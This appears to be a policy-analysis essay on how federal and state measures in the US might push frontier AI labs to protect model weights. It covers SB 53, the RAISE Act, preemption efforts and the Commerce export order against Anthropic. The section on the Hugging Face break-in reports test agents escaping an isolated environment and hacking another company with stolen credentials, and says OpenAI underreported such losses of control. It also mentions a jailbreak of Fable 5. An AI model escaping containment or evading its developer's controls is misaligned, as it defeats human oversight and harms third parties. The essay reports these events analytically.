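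The known terms come from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whose employees. If the limits apply to the developer's own staff, a participating company would have to adopt for a month some of the controls that a security standard would require all year. If they apply only to government reviewers, the framework would not improve the company's own security.

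Even on the more generous reading, the protection would start late. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release rather than early versions. A spy could steal the weights during the months before that, and companies may also have powerful models that they use internally and never release. The exclusion of open models matters less for theft, since anyone can already download their weights. (Officials were considering whether to bring such models in, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported.)

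People who otherwise disagree about AI policy criticized the secrecy. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, as objecting that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the framework is too burdensome, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

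Secrecy does not necessarily weaken a threat against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because they know the terms. But it makes it harder for others, including customers, journalists and most members of Congress, to notice and criticise a company that breaks its commitments, because they have not read them.

### Does a disclaimer destroy a threat?

There is a straightforward argument that it has. The president has put in writing that his new scheme is not a step towards compulsory licensing. In the previous section's example, a company had to lower its chance of a mandate by 25 percentage points before $200 million of security paid for itself. Suppose the company expected a 40% chance of a mandate if it did nothing, and the president's statement cut that to 20%. Even perfect compliance could then lower the chance by only 20 points, so the company would not spend the $200 million.

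The promise was public, which makes this worse. Halfteck argued that legislators can make a threat believable by committing themselves in advance. A public commitment to hold back should be believable too, because a president who breaks it looks foolish or dishonest. The episode in May also suggested to companies that lobbying can be much cheaper than compliance, since a few conversations overnight were enough to stop the signing, and the review period that came back was a third as long.

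One reply is that the disclaimer may not be permanent, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time. Trump revoked Biden's order, and he or a successor could revoke this one as easily. A company designing a secure data centre in late 2026 has to think beyond January 2029, when the next president takes office. But frequent reversals also make it less worthwhile to comply, since a future president may impose a mandate even on companies that behaved well under this one.

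A stronger reply starts from section 5, which left the agencies' legal powers unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used one of those powers to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the result as "effectively creating a licensing regime". The disclaimer did not prevent this because the department relied on export law rather than section 3, so companies could not treat the disclaimer as a promise that Washington would leave their models alone.

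Law firms told clients not to take the word "voluntary" too literally. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. They saw no penalties for staying out, but warned that companies that did might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray called the framework "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow" and expects that if most companies join, it may become a standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company.

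These forecasts warrant some skepticism. Law firms are paid to warn clients about what might happen, and they hedge nearly every sentence on the subject with "could" or "may". It would also be hard to base a standard of care on a document that few people have seen. More importantly for lab security, the firms foresee an obligation to let the government examine models before release, which a company could fully meet while guarding its weights poorly.

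The behaviour of the order's opponents may be better evidence. Meyer's account of the European freight case implies that companies fight a threat only when they think it is real. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks fought a voluntary programme, which suggests that at least some of them thought it might become mandatory. But they may have objected only to the 90-day wait, without expecting a law.

### Power and will

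Without a new law from Congress, the executive branch cannot make every frontier developer isolate its servers or vet its staff, but it can control exports of weights and attach conditions to licences. The Diffusion Rule is the best evidence that Commerce believed its export powers let it set security conditions, at least for weights held abroad. Nobody enforced the rule, so companies had little reason to test that view in court. Commerce has rescinded the rule but keeps its powers under the statute, and the November chip restrictions show how quickly it can put a new rule into force.

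The administration's willingness to regulate is harder to judge because it varies so much by subject. Since January 2025 it has dropped or declined to enforce the standing duties that touched on model weights. It chose self-regulation again in September 2026, when six companies signed the White House accord, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But it has also acted suddenly against a single company and tightened the rules on chips. Axios calls this mixture a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards.

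The threat also depends on which officials have influence, so a company trying to predict what Washington will do about security next year has to guess who will be in charge. By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gained influence, while Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about how the administration should respond to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, although Commerce issued it.

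On this record, a company could reasonably expect no general security standard from the White House but fear an abrupt intervention after an alarming event, such as a confirmed theft of model weights by China. That fear gives the company some reason to invest in security, because better security makes a theft less likely. But it also gives the company a reason to search less thoroughly for intruders, because an undiscovered theft would not prompt an intervention.

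## Can the states still threaten if Washington overrides their laws?

A company that expects no general security standard from the White House still has to deal with California and New York, which have passed laws that explicitly mention model weights. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws. The strength of a state's threat therefore depends on what its law requires and whether federal efforts to override it succeed.

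### What the two laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders.

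SB 53 does not specify how good those practices must be, so a company could comply by describing weak ones. But the law requires the company to follow whatever it publishes and forbids it from misleading the public about whether it does. The company can lower its standards later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws. The state amended the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers have to register with it and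 pay its costs.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty on model weights | Publish and follow a description of how the company secures unreleased weights | The same, but the description must be "in detail" |
| When the company must report a weight theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
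| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general; the new office can fine companies that fail to register |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

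The reporting rules leave a large gap for espionage. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the theft would probably injure nobody, at least at first, and the company would not have to tell either state.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may partly make up for this. They cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, which for this purpose include weight thefts that cause only property damage. A security engineer who knew the company was ignoring its published practices could tell the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. SB 53 does not provide for inspections, so such a tip may be the state's best chance of finding out.

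The penalties are small. Because the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of the company's revenue the year before. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. In the earlier example, where good security cost $200 million, the attorney general would have to prove 200 violations before the fines matched that cost, though the law does not explain how to count violations, and a court might count one long failure as many. New York's maximum fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut them by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

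California came closer to a real security standard in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, sponsored SB 1047, which would have required reasonable protection against unauthorised access to models, including by the kind of sophisticated hackers who work for governments. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

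### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Democrats and many Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The annual defence bill was an obvious candidate because Congress almost always passes it, but in early December House leaders left preemption out of it.

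Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. As printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it gives several parts of the government a role:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
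- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers must draft legislation to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

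The FCC's task matters most for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both are mainly reporting and disclosure laws. The order also tells Commerce to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by making AI companies disclose information. But the order names only one state law, Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disadvantage protected groups.

The order's carve-outs for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI limit only what the two advisers may propose to Congress. The task force could still sue over a state law on any of those subjects. The order leaves room for other carve-outs but does not list lab security.

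The advisers' work led to a legislative framework in March 2026. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) says the framework urges Congress to preempt state laws inconsistent with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, probably including both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed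 Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have extended a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Associated Press reported "withering criticism" from important members of both parties. According to Transformer, by December 2026 none of the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI would have overridden stronger state laws.

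### Why an executive order is not enough

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law under the Supremacy Clause. An executive order can do so only if it rests on one of these, and Congress has passed no statute that gives the president power to override state AI laws. Trump's order implies as much by committing the administration to work with Congress on a national standard and presenting the other measures as a stopgap.

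A president acting alone cannot erase state AI laws, but a federal agency can preempt state law by regulation if Congress has given it authority over the subject. The privacy group EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase these laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), is therefore too sweeping about agencies. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, so the FCC would have to persuade a court that this includes how a company trains an AI model or guards its weights. It lost the Comcast case on similar grounds, even though that case concerned an internet provider, whose business is closer to communications than an AI developer's.

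California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others had already objected to an FCC inquiry into preempting state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The FTC has clear authority over deceptive business practices, but under the order it would issue only a policy statement, which would not bind a court.

Even without a new federal rule, the task force can also ask judges to strike down a state law. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument looks difficult to make against SB 53, which treats companies from California and elsewhere alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

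The First Amendment may be a bigger problem for California. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for X, Elon Musk's social media company, in its challenge to part of a California law that made such companies report how they moderated hate speech and other controversial content. Lawyers could argue that SB 53 likewise forces companies to publish opinions about risk. The argument seems weaker for the clause on model weights, because describing how a company guards its servers is closer to factual disclosure than to political opinion.

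### What the Justice Department has done

By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money from one, the Associated Press reported. The Justice Department had instead intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit the company had already filed over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado repealed the law, but federal intervention was at most one of the causes, because the state had already postponed the law once under industry pressure before the lawsuit. In July the administration published another proposal against state AI laws, which specifically mentioned Colorado's even though it had already been repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

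In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. A federal judge was then deciding whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department's support for xAI is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not interfere with state laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children.

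Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to have faced a federal challenge by early December 2026. The RAISE Act may have avoided one because it is not yet in force. SB 53 may have avoided one because the Justice Department has so far relied on a company to bring the lawsuit, and large developers may see little reason to challenge a law that requires so little of them. But the department can sue without a company's help, so SB 53's supporters can't rely on developers staying out of court.

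The order has done little to deter the states from regulating AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, and that some sponsors were Republicans. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring independent auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says Illinois and New York have followed California's example, and suggests that experience with SB 53 could inform federal policy too.

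### The Hugging Face break-in

A serious incident in July 2026 tested what a state could do when its AI law did not apply. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders reached five customer datasets.

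OpenAI itself revealed the incident, though SB 53 did not require it to. State officials concluded that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, Pho reports. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the law's other grounds for reporting mostly concern catastrophic harm or deception that makes such harm more likely. Wiener called settling for the narrower law a mistake.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing developers' internal controls. These measures are closer to a security standard than anything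 now in SB 53, but OpenAI was concerned about intrusions by its own models, not by foreign spies.

California attorney general Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September without waiting for the legislature, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He already had some leverage over the company, because in 2025 he had cleared its restructuring on condition that it made binding security commitments. These included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Attorneys general in other states also demanded answers from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows.

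On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two general laws that long predate modern AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

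OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. Each penalty would be far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but a single case under the Unfair Competition Law can involve hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 misleading communications. Court-ordered changes could cost OpenAI even more if they required it to rebuild its testing systems or delay its research.

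The case shows that a state can act against a leading developer within four months, without a new law or federal permission. Winning is much harder. The Johnson & Johnson case took about six years from the first complaint to the appeal ruling, and a court may not accept that an AI company's testing practices are a public nuisance.

### Agents getting out and spies getting in

California's lawsuit is about agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems, and nobody has alleged that the agents or anyone else stole OpenAI's model weights. Some of the remedies would help against both escape and theft. Limiting what test machines can send to the internet and watching for unusual use of credentials makes it harder for an agent to get out and for a spy to copy a large weights file. But a company could do all this and still fail to vet its staff or protect its buildings, and a patient intelligence service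 might try those weaknesses first.

The same general laws would be more awkward to use against a company that had let China steal its model. The company would be a victim of the theft, and most of the harm would be to national security, which is mainly a federal concern. A claim of deception would probably be easier to prove, for example if the company had told customers that its weights were safe from state hackers when its own staff had warned otherwise. A careful company can reduce that risk by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish something about how they protect unreleased weights, but they can still commit to little.

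It is also unclear what a company must do to avoid being sued. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, yet Bonta's suit names only OpenAI. If he chose OpenAI because it caused the most damage or hid the most incidents, other companies have a good reason to improve their controls and disclose failures. If they think he chose it because it was the most visible, they may instead keep quiet about incidents that no law makes them report. The allegation about undisclosed incidents supports the first explanation, though the courts have not yet tested it.

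### Does pending preemption weaken the threat?

A company deciding whether to spend money on security must consider how long a state's law will last. In the earlier example of a strong threat, $200 million of security was worth $230 million to the company, $180 million of it from the lower chance of a mandate. Suppose the mandate would come from a state, and the company sees a one-in-four chance that Congress will preempt it and put nothing in its place. The security is then worth only $185 million, less than it costs, so the company will not buy it. In this example, any chance of preemption above one in six would change the decision.

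If Congress replaces state laws with a federal standard, a company no longer gains by waiting, because it still faces a mandate. The 2025 moratorium would have weakened the states' threats far more than the June 2026 draft, since it offered nothing in exchange, while the later draft included audits. How much those audits would have improved lab security depends on whether the auditors had to test companies' defences against theft.

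State laws can also make companies more willing to accept a federal one. American carmakers came to accept national emission standards in the 1960s after California set its own and other states looked likely to follow. Congress set a national standard and overrode most state rules, though California kept the right to set stricter ones. Similarly, an AI developer that has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois may prefer one federal rule to three sets of reports and deadlines. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden some state laws. But a company that wants a single rule may well want a weak one, so its support for federal legislation is not evidence that it would welcome strict security requirements.

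Congress has failed to pass preemption for more than a year, and supporters have had to offer more in return with each attempt. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' gains in the November midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could help bring about a federal standard. On that evidence, an AI company would be unwise to ignore a state law in the hope that Congress will soon override it. But it has much less to fear from the current laws, since neither California nor New York requires it to protect its weights to any particular level.

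Europe's AI Act goes further. It requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Congress cannot preempt the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

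## What did the June 2026 export order on Anthropic show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that caused the company's two newest models to go offline worldwide within five hours. They came back online 18 days later. No state or European regulator had done anything as drastic to a leading AI company, and the episode is the best evidence so far that the federal government will act against one. Whether the order gives companies a reason to guard their models better depends on what officials wanted from Anthropic and how far their legal power extends.

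### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted organisations that defend important systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to everyone. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a reprinted Financial Times report, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable days before the release.

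Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and security officials had begun to distrust how it ran Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies the company, which denies any such ties. According to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026), officials then considered export controls but held off after Anthropic cut off the company's access.

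Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. The administration says officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. Company officials replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same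 things. In both accounts, the government made an informal demand first and Anthropic did not meet it, but the two sides dispute whether the company had a fair chance to do so.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make either model available abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

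Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Sacks thought the jailbreak was far more serious and compared what it unlocked to a cyber weapon. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the government published no evidence of its own, though Moussouris's knowledge of the report gives her view some weight.

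### What it took to lift the order

At first Anthropic could not have known what would end the shutdown, because officials described at least three different conditions. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. Another told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods.

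Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks were at an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also restored access for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

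On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A licensing authority would use the same language, yet Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed mandatory licensing four weeks earlier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

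Anthropic described its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it unlocked abilities that other tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find.

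Anthropic wrote that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the patch was a small improvement to safeguards the government's own testers already rated highly, and the promises of access and cooperation may have mattered more. None of the changes Anthropic listed involved protecting model weights, vetting staff or keeping spies out.

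### OpenAI's staggered release

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It opened the model to the public on 9 July.

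OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. But in its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department sent OpenAI no letter, and it may not have needed to. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had already described its ultimate effect to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House." If companies believe a threat, the government should rarely have to carry it out, and OpenAI's quick agreement to stagger its release fits that. This is not conclusive, because OpenAI might have limited the release anyway, as Anthropic had chosen to do in April when it gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners. But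 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was staggering the release because the government had asked it to, according to The Information.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department gets its licensing power from the Export Control Reform Act, which covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Act's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. In these rules, "technology" roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

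Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled blueprints to a French engineer in California is legally an export to France. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown explains. One is a section of the Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

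The letter went well beyond those countries and covered every foreign national, so Anthropic could not serve a Canadian hospital or a Chinese intelligence agency. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly, although it accepted that officials had reason to worry about foreign military intelligence services obtaining the models. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

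The biggest legal difficulty is that customers never receive the model. They send requests to a server that the company controls and get answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, source code or architecture. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law unless the user received the underlying technology or code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought the department did not yet have that power.

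Commerce could answer that distillation lets a rival copy a model through its answers, so giving access might amount to slowly releasing the model. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code that people can hardly read. Giving a foreign national in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly, since they reveal less about the model than object code does about its source code.

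Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests the government could also argue that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build, say, a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including its help with recipes and spreadsheets. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

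Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood "on very shaky legal ground". Both may be right, since a court could accept that some uses of a model fall under export law and still reject a ban on all uses.

The case for controlling model weights is much stronger. Copying weights to a server in another country sends the weights themselves abroad, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export law. The Harvard essay also says that giving a foreign employee direct access to weights is probably a release. Weights have had no separate entry on the control list since Commerce rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but section 744.22 covers any item subject to the regulations, so an "is informed" letter doesn't require one. Some doubt remains because "technology" must be necessary for some other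 controlled item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one.

### A power that falls on foreign staff

An order limited to weights would hardly affect customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers, but it would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Frontier companies rely heavily on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that such an order could lock out some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government. If it lasted, talented foreigners might stop coming. In June, Anthropic's foreign staff did lose access to the company's own models until the second letter exempted them.

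Giving fewer people access to the weights makes theft harder, because a foreign intelligence service has fewer employees to recruit or blackmail. But nationality is a crude way to decide who gets access, because an American with gambling debts can be a greater risk than a trustworthy Canadian. Export law also mainly governs whom a company gives its technology to, so a company could hold a licence for every foreign employee and still keep its weights on a badly defended server.

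Commerce could do more for security by attaching conditions to the licences. It might let foreign researchers keep working with the weights as long as their employer isolated the servers, logged every access and let outside experts try to break in. The Diffusion Rule took a similar approach to weights stored abroad. A frontier company could barely function without its foreign staff, so it would find such a licence very hard to refuse. The government would then have something close to a security standard without a new law from Congress.

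One practical obstacle is that somebody has to judge whether a company's defences are good enough, and the bureau is short of people. In Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the bureau's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was seeking money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The other obstacle is the size of the penalty for refusing. Barring a leading company's foreign researchers from its models could give China the lead that the controls are meant to protect, so the company might reasonably doubt that the government would do it. Daniels saw the same weakness in the threat to close failing schools.

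### A lawsuit without a ruling

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the export order in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency economic powers.

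Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers warning that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". No court decided whether using a model remotely is an export, so the government could send another company the same letter without either side knowing how the law applies.

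Comcast had challenged a doubtful federal power in court and won, while Madison River, a tiny company, had paid. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, but it acted more like Madison River than Comcast. The time a lawsuit would take probably explains this better than the cost. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and lost customers to its rivals every day it was offline, while a court case could have taken months or years. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded from the episode that negotiating may get a company faster and better results than suing.

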